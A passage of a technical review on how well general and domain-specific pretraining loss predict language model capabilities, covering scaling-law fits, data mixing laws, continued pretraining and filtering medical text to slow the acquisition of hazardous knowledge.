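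The comparison does not need much text. Huang and colleagues varied the web sample from 50,000 to 100 million characters and found that the correlation with knowledge scores stopped improving at around 3 million. That is 60 to 100 research papers, at 30,000 to 50,000 characters each. The figure comes from one field and from models that differ a lot in ability. Separating two similar models would take more text.

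### The dispute over the straight line

Xuyang and colleagues repeated the programming comparison in 2025 with newer code models and the same three Python benchmarks, and found no clear relation between loss and score. They suspected that unreliable scores were the cause. Some developers mix instruction data into pretraining, which raises benchmark results, and the developers' self-reported scores were inconsistent.

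They then built a broader test covering several programming languages and four kinds of task (writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code) and gave every model the same brief training in answer format. Loss was again correlated with performance, but this time with the logarithm of the score (−0.956). A given fall in loss therefore multiplies the score by a fixed factor, rather than adding a fixed number of points as a straight line would. Xuyang and colleagues argue that the earlier straight line was one end of this curve, where the bend is hard to see.

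The difference matters when an evaluator extrapolates from weak models to strong ones. Suppose a score doubles each time loss falls by 0.05, from 10% at a loss of 0.35 to 20% at 0.30. At 0.25 the score will be 40%, but a straight line through the first two points predicts 30%, so an evaluator who relied on the line would underestimate the next model. Neither shape can hold everywhere, since a score cannot go above 100%.

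The evidence for the curve is reasonable but not decisive. Xuyang and colleagues report a typical error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for the straight line, but these can't be compared directly because the first is an error in the logarithm of the score and the second is an error in the score itself. The fits for single kinds of task were clearly worse than the fit for all tasks combined. Results for repair were especially scattered because it had few test cases, all of them hard. The fit was good for Python but poor for SQL, a language for querying databases. Xuyang and colleagues say the fit is not accurate enough to calculate a model's score from its loss. They measured loss only on code, so their study does not show whether loss on code predicts programming scores better than loss on other text.

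### Noise in the scores

Loss and benchmark scores can correlate weakly because the loss is a poor predictor or because the score is a poor measure. Huang and colleagues found a clear case of the second problem in MMLU. They normally gave each model only the question and checked which answer it assigned the highest probability. When they switched to the usual multiple-choice format, which lists the options, the correlation became much weaker. Yi-34b's score rose from 55.0% to 76.4%, while Falcon-7b's fell from 41.9% to 27.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, even though the models' losses had not changed. Tests of hazardous knowledge often use the multiple-choice format too.

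Familiarity with a type of question has a similar effect. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that public models rank differently on GSM8K and MathQA, although both test mathematics. After reinforcement learning (training by reward) on each task, the models' rankings agreed much more closely. No single measure of loss could have predicted both original rankings well.

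Loss is hardest to test as a predictor of scores among small models of similar ability. *Paloma* (2023), a collection of 16 sources of text for measuring loss, compared six models trained on different data mixtures. No single source gave losses that predicted the models' rankings well on all eight tasks. But the rankings on each task were themselves inconsistent, with an average correlation of only 0.513 between one checkpoint and the next. Even a loss that measured ability perfectly would therefore have looked like a mediocre predictor.

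### Nearly ten thousand websites

Huang and colleagues chose their texts by hand, while Thrush and colleagues selected theirs statistically. They measured the losses of 90 public models on pages from 9,841 websites and, for each site, calculated how closely the models' ranking by loss matched their ranking on a benchmark. They wanted to find good training text, but their results also show when the choice of text matters for predicting benchmark scores.

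For each website *j*, they compared every pair of models *k* and *l*:

$$\gamma_j = \sum_{k \neq l} \operatorname{sign}(y_k - y_l)\,\bigl(\operatorname{rank}_j(x_k) - \operatorname{rank}_j(x_l)\bigr).$$

Here *y* is a model's error rate on the benchmark and *x* is its loss on the site. A pair of models adds to the total if the one with more errors also has the higher loss, and it adds more if the two are far apart in the ranking. The table counts each pair once for three models, A, B and C, where A makes the fewest errors and C the most.

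| Website | Loss ranks of A, B, C | A and B | A and C | B and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3 | +1 | +2 | +1 | 4 |
| Second | 2, 1, 3 | −1 | +1 | +2 | 2 |
| Third | 3, 2, 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −4 |

Thrush and colleagues used ranks because a few models had extreme losses that distorted calculations with the raw values. To compare sites, they express ranks as fractions between 0 and 1 and average over all pairs of models. With many models, perfect agreement gives a coefficient of about 0.33, because two random fractions differ by a third on average. A coefficient of 0.33 is therefore close to the maximum, though it would be weak on the usual scale.

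They calculated these coefficients for the average score on 22 benchmarks, using two pools of web text. In a pool that other researchers had already filtered for quality and English, the coefficients ran from 0.23 to 0.33, and the vast majority were above 0.29. Loss on almost any site in that pool could be used to rank the models about equally well. In the raw pool, the coefficients ran from −0.07 to 0.32, so ranking the models by loss was nearly perfect on some sites and useless on others. Choosing text by its coefficient improved training data from the raw pool but not from the filtered one.

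The choice of text therefore matters when the candidates differ greatly, as texts in different languages do, but hardly matters among ordinary English pages, where the best predictors can look arbitrary. The ten sites that best predicted ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, included two eye-care practices, two children's hospitals and an animal hospital. Even across languages, the chosen text matched the benchmark only loosely. In one calculation with a larger supply of text, the method chose 53% French and 37% Spanish for a benchmark in Spanish.

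Exploit code differs from ordinary web pages much more than virology papers do, because the papers are English prose. Domain loss may therefore improve predictions more in cybersecurity than in virology. This is an inference from results on websites, and none of these studies used hazardous text.

Many of the models whose scores Thrush and colleagues predicted badly had trained on unusual data, such as code, several languages or text written by GPT-4. Unusual designs and very large or small vocabularies did not make predictions worse. A model trained heavily on virology would also have unusual training data, so a fit based on ordinary models might predict its scores poorly, even though it is the kind of model for which evaluators would most want a warning.

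### One factor behind most scores

Loss on almost any text can predict most benchmarks because benchmark scores largely rise and fall together. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first sum, roughly an average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. The second sum emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming.

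Mathematics and programming are also the fields where loss on web text predicted scores worst among Huang and colleagues' models. Both results suggest that technical ability varies somewhat independently of general ability, although general ability accounts for most of the differences between models. It is unknown whether knowledge of biology also varies this way, because none of the benchmarks measures it separately.

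Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the connection to hazards. They built a similar general score from 12 benchmarks and compared it with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. They report negative correlations because they count hazardous knowledge as a lower safety score. With the signs reversed, the rank correlations for chat models are:

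| Hazardous knowledge | With general capability score | With estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

An evaluator could thus rank these models quite well on hazardous knowledge by estimating how much computing power went into training them, without using any hazardous text. The general score leaves 23% of the variation in biology ranks unexplained, 34% in chemistry and 26% in cybersecurity (one minus the squared correlation). Domain loss could improve the prediction only by explaining part of that remainder, some of which is noise in the tests. Ren and colleagues measured only knowledge, not the ability to help with practical work.

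### How much domain loss adds

Suppose a study of 31 models finds that general loss has a correlation of −0.93 with success, that domain loss has one of −0.95, and that the two losses have a correlation of 0.97 with each other. These numbers are invented, but they resemble the strongest published ones. General loss alone explains 0.93², or 86%, of the variation in success. The share that both losses explain together is

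$$R^2 = \frac{r_G^2 + r_D^2 - 2\,r_G\,r_D\,r_{GD}}{1 - r_{GD}^2} = \frac{0.865 + 0.903 - 1.714}{1 - 0.941} \approx 0.90,$$

where *r_G* and *r_D* are the correlations of general and domain loss with success and *r_GD* is their correlation with each other. Domain loss has a slightly better correlation than general loss, but knowing it raises the explained share only from 86% to 90%. With 31 independent models, the 95% range for that gain runs from less than 1 percentage point to almost 8. Models from the same family are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

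The result depends heavily on the correlation between the two losses. Among the 16 models in the earlier table, web loss correlated at only 0.87 with loss on Python and 0.86 with loss on mathematics papers, so loss on technical text can add more to a prediction based on web loss. The next table applies the same formula to those models.

| Scores to predict | Loss already known | Explained by that loss | After adding loss on matching text |
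|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Web pages | 54% | 87% |
| Programming | Mathematics papers | 81% | 87% |
| Mathematics | Web pages | 63% | 94% |
| Mathematics | Python code | 83% | 93% |

Loss on matching text gives large gains over web loss alone, but much smaller ones when the evaluator already has loss on another technical text. In programming, the gain is then about 5 points, and its 95% range reaches almost to zero because there are so few models. In mathematics, it is still a clear 10 points. All these shares describe the models used in the fit and would probably be lower for new ones. Even adding a column of random numbers would raise the 81% by about 1 point on average.

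Thrush and colleagues tested two ways of predicting a held-out model's benchmark ranking. One used its average loss over all 9,841 websites, and the other weighted the sites by how well loss on them predicted that benchmark among the other models. The weighted version explained 89.1% of the variation for ARC Easy, against 86.1% for the plain average. It did better on seven of the eight benchmarks, by 1 to 4 points, and slightly worse on the eighth.

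None of these differences was statistically significant on its own. Thrush and colleagues calculate that seven wins out of eight would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.035), but this treats the benchmarks as independent, and five of them are the same test in different languages. The gains are about as large as the one in the invented example. They come from choosing among websites, most of which had text similar to the best option.

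The table of 16 models is the more encouraging result for virology or exploit code, because it shows that loss on specialised text can reveal differences between models that loss on web text does not. But we cannot determine what causes those differences by comparing public models. A developer who adds more code to the training data may also filter the data better, train for longer or add practice problems that resemble the benchmarks, and few developers publish enough to separate the effects of these changes.

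## Controlled training runs: predicting one loss from another

Researchers can separate the effects of data, model size, design and training method by training models themselves and changing one thing at a time. Their results mostly agree that general loss nearly determines domain loss when the training data stays the same, so measuring domain loss as well adds little. Models trained on different data can have very different domain losses even if their general loss is the same. These experiments used web text, code, mathematics, legal texts and exam questions, so applying their results to virology or exploit code is an extrapolation.

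### The shifted power law

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, looked for a formula that converts one loss into another. This one fitted their models well:

$$L_1 = K\,(L_0 - E_0)^{\kappa} + E_1.$$

For an evaluator, *L₀* would be general loss and *L₁* domain loss. *E₀* and *E₁* are the irreducible losses on the two texts, so *L₀* − *E₀* is the part of general loss that a larger model or more training could still remove. *K* sets how much domain loss changes with general loss, and *κ* (kappa) sets the shape of the curve. If *κ* is 1, the curve is a straight line, and a fall of 0.10 in general loss comes with a fall of 0.10 × *K* in domain loss. If *κ* is above 1, equal falls in general loss bring smaller and smaller falls in domain loss, and if it is below 1, larger and larger ones.

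The formula follows from a simpler regularity, which is that loss tends to fall as a power of training compute. Suppose that both losses do so, at different speeds:

$$L_0 = E_0 + a_0 C^{-p_0}, \qquad L_1 = E_1 + a_1 C^{-p_1}.$$

Solving the first equation for the compute *C* and substituting it into the second gives the shifted power law, with *κ* = *p₁*/*p₀* and *K* = *a₁*/*a₀*^κ. So *κ* measures how fast the second loss approaches its floor relative to the first. The law can hold even if learning ordinary English doesn't help a model predict virology text, because more compute lowers both losses.

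Brandfonbrener and colleagues used the formula for three kinds of prediction:

- **Train-to-train** compares two models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens from different datasets. Each model's loss is measured on its own dataset.
- **Train-to-test** compares one model's loss on its training dataset with its loss on a different text.
- **Test-to-test** compares two models trained on different datasets, with both losses measured on the same third text.

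To infer domain loss from general loss, an evaluator needs train-to-test prediction. In this kind of prediction, *E₁* is the loss that an unlimited model trained only on the first dataset would still have on the second text.

### Six datasets and 528 models

The six datasets were two collections of web pages (FineWeb and its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu), two broader mixtures (SlimPajama and SmolLM Corpus), a collection of mathematical and scientific text (ProofPile 2) and one of code (StarCoder). Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 88 models of 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on each dataset and fitted the curves to these models. They tested the curves on six models of 3.3 billion parameters, one per dataset, each trained with about 20 times the compute of the largest run used in the fit. The curves generally extrapolated well to these larger models.

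In train-to-train prediction, *κ* ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 over all pairs of datasets, and *K* from 0.55 to 1.72. These are the fitted values when FineWeb-Edu, with an irreducible loss of 1.97, is the starting point:

| Second dataset | *κ* | *K* | *E₁* |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 1.00 | 1.01 | 2.17 |
| SlimPajama | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.97 |
| SmolLM Corpus | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.53 |
| ProofPile 2 | 1.07 | 0.60 | 1.32 |
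| StarCoder | 1.10 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

When extra compute lowers the loss of a FineWeb-Edu model by 0.10, it lowers the loss of the matching code model by only 0.06 to 0.07. The gap between the losses on two texts can therefore change with scale even if the data stays the same. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models at matched compute budgets to track such gaps. If the gap between general and domain loss narrows, an evaluator should first check whether the usual curve predicts it.

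In train-to-test prediction, many of the curves between datasets were also close to straight. The clearest exceptions were the curves from datasets with little or no code, such as FineWeb, to StarCoder. As the models got better at predicting web text, each further improvement lowered their loss on code by less. With invented values of *κ* = 2 and *K* = 1, reducing *L₀* − *E₀* from 1.0 to 0.8 would lower the loss on code by 0.36, but reducing it from 0.4 to 0.2 would lower it by only 0.12. The curves also levelled off well above the loss that models trained on code could reach. An evaluator who drew a straight line through the early points would expect too much progress on code and might raise a false alarm.

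Curves for benchmark questions usually bent the other way. Here *L₁* was the loss on the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. For the school science questions of ARC-Easy, the fit from FineWeb-Edu had *κ* = 0.36, *K* = 4.68 and *E₁* = 0.07. On this curve, each 0.10 drop in general loss lowers the loss on answers by 0.21 between general losses of 2.97 and 2.47, and by 0.32 between 2.47 and 2.22. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that such questions depend on rare parts of the training data, which models learn only if they are large or late in training. If hazardous questions behave the same way, extrapolating in a straight line would give a warning too late.

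A few small models may be enough to find the curve for a new dataset. In one test, Brandfonbrener and colleagues used all 88 models for one dataset but only eight for another. A scaling law (a formula for loss from model size and amount of data) fitted to the eight models alone explained between 45% and 97.5% of the variation in loss across the new dataset's full set of models. When they instead used the eight models to convert the first dataset's law to the new dataset, the converted law explained about 99%.

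Predicting loss on benchmarks was harder. Brandfonbrener and colleagues took a large model trained on FineWeb-Edu and predicted the benchmark losses of a model of the same size trained on another dataset. Assuming the losses would be the same gave an average error of 9% to 25%, depending on the benchmark. Converting the first model's training loss into a prediction reduced the error to between 1.6% and 10.2%. But extrapolating from compute, using the eight small models trained on the new dataset, did nearly as well on most benchmarks and slightly better on one.

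The formula also depends on estimates of irreducible loss. If general loss is 2.3, estimating *E₀* at 1.9 instead of 1.8 shrinks the removable part of the loss from 0.5 to 0.4. At a general loss of 2.0, the same error shrinks it from 0.2 to 0.1. The prediction therefore becomes more sensitive to errors in *E₀* as models approach the irreducible loss. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect poor estimates of irreducible loss to be the main reason their curves would fail beyond the range they tested. Current frontier models are far beyond that range.

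### What moves the curve

All 528 models had the same basic design and training recipe. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 6,000 checkpoints to test whether the curve still held when either changed. For each configuration they fitted a curve to between 200 and 800 checkpoints. They then changed one element, such as the training data, retrained the model from scratch and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve.

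Only changing the data moved the curve relating one loss to the other much. Even removing duplicate documents from one dataset shifted it slightly. Model size, context length and the optimiser settings tested had almost no effect, and the tokenizer and architecture had little. The architectures included Llama, a transformer that can directly use every earlier token in its window, and Mamba, which carries forward a compressed summary of earlier tokens.

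Their results include models of about 420 million parameters, each trained on roughly 8 billion tokens. Two of the training datasets were C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and a version of the Pile, which mixes web pages with code, scientific papers and legal texts. None of the four models below was trained on FineWeb-Edu, so loss on it can serve as a proxy for general loss.

| Model | Training data | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on the Pile | Loss on HellaSwag answers | Loss on MMLU answers |
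|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | The Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.26 | 4.46 |
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.23 | 4.51 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.29 | 4.05 | 2.95 | 5.33 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.31 | 4.13 | 2.94 | 5.04 |

The four models have nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, but on held-out text from the Pile, the models trained on C4 have a loss at least 1.3 higher than those trained on the Pile. The C4 models also do worse on MMLU's exam questions, but better on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Part of the gap on the Pile is probably due to its formats, which only the models trained on it had seen. This explains the MMLU gap less well, because MMLU's questions are not part of either dataset's ordinary text.

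The architecture mattered somewhat more for single benchmarks than in the main comparisons, which used averages over several texts or benchmarks and so smoothed out such differences. After training on FineWeb-Edu, the Llama and Mamba models both had a loss of 2.90 on that dataset, but on the answers to ARC-Easy, the Llama model's loss was 5.73 and the Mamba model's was 5.27.

A group of public models also fell clearly off the expected curves, even though their data and architecture matched. These models use weight tying, using the same table of numbers to read tokens in and to score possible next tokens. Mayilvahanan and colleagues, whose own models did not use weight tying, suggest it as a possible explanation but did not test it.

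A newer training method provides a stronger exception. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, changed how a model combines what it learns from different batches of text, favouring updates that suit several sources at once. They compared two models of 3 billion parameters trained on the same data:

| | Standard method | Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| General loss | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| Loss on a separate held-out collection | 1.302 | 1.290 |
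| Average loss on eight benchmarks | 1.633 | 1.601 |
| Score on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44% | 59% |
| Score on GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.8% | 29.6% |

The difference in benchmark loss is tiny compared with the effect of changing the data, yet the GSM8K score rose by 15 points, so a small departure from the usual curve can matter. However, the same method raised GSM8K by only 2 points in a smaller model, and the GPQA score fell even though loss on GPQA improved. These scores are too noisy to show how much a given change in loss matters.

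*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) provides similar evidence. Weight decay is a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training. A model of about 1 billion parameters reached a general loss of 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1 and 2.706 with a weight decay of 1.0, but the version with the higher loss did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. The comparison does not show whether domain loss would have revealed this advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had compared only weight decays of 0.033 and 0.1, so their finding that optimiser settings hardly matter may not extend to more unusual ones.

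### The same general loss, a different domain loss

Suppose a developer trains one model on a data mixture with a lot of text from some field and another on a mixture with little of it. For simplicity, both models have *E₀* = 1.8 and *κ* = 1, and both reach a general loss of 2.3. All the numbers are invented.

| | Rich mixture | Lean mixture |
|---|---|---|
| *K* | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| *E₁* | 1.2 | 1.4 |
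| Domain loss at a general loss of 2.3 | 0.9 × 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.65 | 1.1 × 0.5 + 1.4 = 1.95 |
| Domain loss at a general loss of 2.1 | 0.9 × 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.47 | 1.1 × 0.3 + 1.4 = 1.73 |
| Lowest possible domain loss | 1.20 | 1.40 |

Within either column, general loss determines domain loss exactly. An evaluator who has measured both losses on a few small models can find the constants and calculate the domain loss of every later model trained on that mixture, so measuring it would mostly confirm the calculation. In the earlier equation *D* = *a* + *bG* + *r*, the remainder *r* would be close to zero.

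General loss does not predict the difference between the columns. Both models have a general loss of 2.3, but their domain losses differ by 0.30. If models begin to succeed at some task when domain loss reaches 1.65, the rich model has already reached that threshold at a general loss of 2.3, while the lean model reaches it only at about 2.03.

Evaluators who use general loss as an alarm would need a different threshold for each mixture. If they set it at 2.03, based on models trained on the lean mixture, a model trained on the rich mixture could succeed at the task long before the alarm went off. If they set it at 2.30, based on the rich mixture, a model trained on the lean mixture would set off a false alarm. A domain loss threshold of 1.65 would work for both, provided that domain loss has the same relation to success in both.

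Brandfonbrener and colleagues found some evidence for that condition on harmless benchmarks. They plotted error rates for models trained on six datasets. Against training loss, each dataset gave a different curve, but against loss on the correct answers, models from all six fell roughly on a single curve, although this pattern may break down for weak models. Loss on the answers therefore accounted for most of the effect of training data on performance. Domain loss would probably account for less, because papers from the same field are much further from the task than the test's answers are.

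General loss may be enough to predict domain loss during the main part of a single training run, because the data mixture often stays the same. Developers usually revise their data between model generations, so evaluators comparing generations should expect the curve relating the two losses to have moved.

### Predicting domain loss from the mixture

A developer who knows the mixture can try to predict domain loss before training the large model. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, fitted this formula to models of a fixed size, trained on a fixed number of tokens:

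$$L_i = c_i + k_i \exp\Bigl(\sum_j t_{ij}\, r_j\Bigr).$$

*L_i* is the loss on field *i*, and *r_j* is the share of the training data that comes from field *j*. The constant *c_i* is the part of the loss that the mixture does not affect, and *k_i* sets the size of the rest. Each *t_ij* measures how text from field *j* affects loss on field *i*, and is negative if the text lowers that loss. If only a field's own text matters, and *c* = 1.0, *k* = 1.5 and *t* = −3 (again invented), the loss is 2.50 with none of that text in training, 2.11 with a share of 10%, 1.82 with 20% and 1.33 with 50%, so the first few per cent lower it the most.

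Ye and colleagues trained models on 32 mixtures of code, books and web pages. They fitted the formula to 24 mixtures and used it to predict the losses for the other eight. The average error was 0.037 for code and less than 0.01 for books and web pages. Always guessing the middle of the observed range would have given errors of 0.88 for code, 0.13 for books and 0.10 for web pages. Loss on code therefore depended far more on the mixture than loss on the other two, partly because some mixtures contained no code. *Aioli* (2024) checked the same kind of formula in six data settings and found that it explained 99% of the variation in loss on average.

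Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, added model size *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

$$L = E + \frac{1}{\sum_i C_i h_i^{\gamma_i}} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here *h_i* is the share of field *i* in the training mixture, and the other letters are constants to fit. In this additive version, changing the mixture shifts the loss by the same amount at every scale. Scaling up two equally large models trained on different mixtures would therefore improve both on the field's text but leave the gap between them unchanged. In a joint version, *A* and *B* depend on the mixture, so the gap can grow or shrink with scale.

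They fitted both versions to models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then predicted the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion:

| Held-out text | Error, additive version | Error, joint version |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages (C4) | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| Questions and answers (StackExchange) | 0.36% | 0.47% |
| Web pages (CommonCrawl) | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| Books | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| Code (GitHub) | 1.17% | 2.51% |
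| Scientific papers | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Wikipedia | 4.45% | 2.09% |

These errors are small enough to detect a major change in the mixture. In the example of the rich and lean mixtures, a 2% error would be about 0.03, compared with a difference of 0.30. When two mixtures are similar, the errors are too large for a prediction to replace a measurement. The errors also tend to be larger for code and scientific papers, the categories that include exploit code and virology, than for web pages. Neither version is clearly better, so it is unclear whether a gap caused by the mixture persists as models grow. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) proposes another formula in which the effect of the mixture depends on model size.

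Shukor and colleagues also showed that the mixture of training data can greatly affect scores. They used their formula to find the mixture that would minimise loss on OpenHermes, a small collection of high-quality text that was not among the training domains. In single runs, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on that mixture scored 37% on MMLU, while a model of the same size trained on as many tokens in the dataset's usual proportions scored 25%, which is what guessing would give.

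*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) offers a reason for these patterns. It assumes that fields share their most common skills, such as grammar and basic logic, but have separate rare ones. A model can learn only a limited number of skills, and it learns those that most reduce its training loss. If the developer adds more text from one field, that field's rare skills reduce the loss more, so the model learns them in place of rare skills from other fields. With a fixed mixture, increasing the model's capacity would lower both general and domain loss along a stable curve. A new mixture would divide the capacity differently and so produce a new curve.

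The formulas fitted the losses better than earlier ones and used fewer constants. Assuming that rare skills are entirely separate is a simplification, but the fit stayed accurate on artificial data in which up to 40% of those skills overlapped. Virology shares a lot of specialised knowledge with medicine and molecular biology, so if the theory is right, a developer could lower loss on virology papers by adding medical text to the training data, even after removing every paper on viruses.

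Mixture laws are hard to apply to hazards mainly because hazardous text makes up a very small part of most training data. Shukor and colleagues kept each field above a minimum share, such as 10%. Ye and colleagues included mixtures without one of the fields, but the smallest nonzero share they tried was 12.5%. Neither study examined shares between 0.01% and 0.1%, so the formulas might not describe the effect of raising virology's share from one to the other.

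Virology text is scarce, so a developer who wants more of it in the mixture may have to show the model the same papers repeatedly. Shukor and colleagues instead assume an endless supply of new text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) gives a formula that accounts for repetition. A simpler formula that treated tokens from all fields as interchangeable failed completely, so the total amount of training text is not enough to predict loss on a scarce field.

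Predicting a field's loss without training on its text would take even less compute. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) does this when the target data is a known transformation of the source data, by calculating how much information the transformation preserves. This method is hard to apply to virology because no known transformation turns web pages into virology papers.

### When the data changes partway through training

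Mixture laws like these assume that the proportions stay fixed throughout training. Developers often change them, for example by training a general model further on code or medical text. This is called continued pretraining if the new text replaces the old. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term midtraining when the developer keeps some general text in the mixture.

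In *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025) trained models of 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters on FineWeb, then continued training them on Knowledge-Pile, a more specialised collection. After the switch, loss on Knowledge-Pile fell while loss on FineWeb tended to rise. An evaluator who tracked only FineWeb loss would have concluded that the models were getting worse, even though they were improving in the new field.

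They describe the change as a move between two curves. One is the loss the model would have had if training had continued on the old data, and the other is the loss it would have had if it had trained on the new data from the start. After the switch, the model leaves the first curve and approaches the second. The distance from the first curve is

$$\Delta L = B\,\bigl[1 - (1 + aS)^{-\beta}\bigr],$$

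where *S* is the amount of training since the switch, counted as the sum of the learning rates (the sizes of the updates at each step), and *B*, *a* and *β* are constants. *B* is the total shift after unlimited training, and it is negative for a loss that the new data improves. With invented values of *B* = −0.5, *a* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, domain loss is 0.25 below the old curve after 3 units of training. It takes another 12 units to move the next 0.125. Much of the change therefore comes soon after the switch.

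In their experiments, the shift did not depend on when the switch happened or on the size of the model. It was larger for legal texts, which differ more from web pages, and smaller when they mixed some of the old data into the new. If this holds for hazardous fields, a developer could measure the shift on a small model before continuing to train a large one. Ye and colleagues also used their mixture law in continued pretraining to find how much of the original data a model needs to avoid getting worse at general text.

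Evaluators have to separate the effect of new data from the effect of the learning rate. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which makes loss fall quickly even if the data stays the same. If general and domain loss fall together, the learning rate may be the reason. If domain loss falls while general loss rises, the new data is a more likely reason.

The learning rate also affects how well a model later adapts to a new field. Wang and colleagues found that models reached a lower domain loss when continued pretraining began before their learning rate had been lowered much. Lowering the learning rate improves general loss in the short term, so a model with worse general loss could learn a new field better than one with better general loss.

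Anyone can fine-tune a model with public parameters on a hazardous field, so the released model's domain loss may be a poor guide to the loss that someone could reach. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) predicts the loss after fine-tuning by first predicting the model's domain loss from pretraining compute, then subtracting the expected improvement from fine-tuning. That improvement follows a power law in the number of pretraining steps. Before releasing a model, a developer could use the same method to estimate how far fine-tuning would lower its loss on virology papers, but would have to fine-tune several earlier checkpoints on such papers to fit the power law.

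## Models trained with less or more of one domain's text

Removing one field's text from the training data, or adding more of it, can change domain loss a lot while barely changing general loss. Researchers can then test which of the two losses better predicts task success. If success on medical questions depended only on general ability, a model trained without medical text would answer them about as well as an ordinary model with the same general loss. If success depends on domain loss, the model will score lower on medical questions but about the same on other tasks.

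In the experiments so far, models with lower loss on a domain's text have also done better on tasks in that domain. But most of these experiments removed nearly all of the domain's text at once, and the resulting models often scored close to chance. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much a smaller change in loss would affect performance.

### Removing medicine

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on web pages selected for educational value. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous field and tried to leave knowledge of biology intact. Their definition of medicine covers what is useful in a clinic, including virology and immunology, but not epidemiology or non-medical genetics.

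They compared models trained on all the text with models trained under three kinds of filtering:

- Document filtering deletes every document that a classifier labels as medical.
- Loss masking lets the model read medical tokens but does not train it to predict them.
- Token removal also replaces the medical tokens with a placeholder, so the model never reads them.

The last two methods, which filter tokens, can be more precise than document filtering because medical text is scattered across the web. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token, and in the documents that the classifier labelled as medical, only half of the tokens were medical. Document filtering therefore misses a lot of medical text and removes a lot of other text.

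Rathi and Radford measured loss on three collections of papers: PubMed for medicine, bioRxiv for biology, and arXiv and PhilPapers for everything else. The biology papers serve as a control because they share the format of medical papers and much of their vocabulary. In models of 521 million parameters, token filtering reached the same medical loss as document filtering but had a lower loss on biology.

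They also removed tokens unrelated to each collection's subject before scoring, so their loss on medical text leaves out much of the ordinary English that makes up most of a paper. Loss on whole papers would probably have changed less.

### Converting loss into effective compute

It is hard to judge from the raw numbers whether a rise in loss is large. As Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering*, lowering loss from 10 to 9 takes far less data and compute than lowering it from 3 to 2. Both studies therefore convert loss into effective compute, the training compute that an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. Rathi and Radford do this in four steps:

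1. Train ordinary models of several sizes and measure their medical loss.
2. Plot loss against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, and join the points with straight lines.
3. Find the point on this curve where an ordinary model has the same medical loss as the filtered model. The compute at that point is the filtered model's effective compute in medicine.
4. Divide the compute that the filtered model actually used by its effective compute. The result is the slowdown.

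Suppose four ordinary models have these medical losses (all the numbers in this example are invented):

| Training compute | Medical loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.50 |
| 100 | 3.06 |
| 1,000 | 2.68 |

A filtered model trained with 1,000 units of compute has a medical loss of 3.26, which is between the second and third rows. If those rows have compute *C₁* and *C₂* and losses *L₁* and *L₂*, and the filtered model has loss *L_f*, its effective compute *C_b* is given by

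$$\ln C_b = \ln C_1 + \frac{\ln L_1 - \ln L_f}{\ln L_1 - \ln L_2}\,(\ln C_2 - \ln C_1).$$

The fraction is about 0.53, so the effective compute is about 34 units. The filtered model used 1,000 units to learn as much medicine, measured by loss, as an ordinary model learns with 34, which is about a 30-fold slowdown.

For Rathi and Radford's largest models, document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30 times, and token removal produced a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. The larger figure is less certain because it seems to require extending the curve below their smallest ordinary model. They increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the size, and the smallest ordinary model used about 1/900 of the compute of the largest.

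In the example, a filtered model with a medical loss of 4.48 would have a higher loss than every ordinary model in the table. Extending the line through the first two rows to this loss gives an effective compute of 0.14 and a slowdown of about 7,000-fold. Along that line, loss falls by 12.5% for every tenfold increase in compute. If it fell by 20% in the range below the smallest model, the slowdown would be about 3,200-fold. The safest conclusion from the published figure is that token removal left the largest model with a higher medical loss than the smallest ordinary model, which used about 1/900 as much compute.

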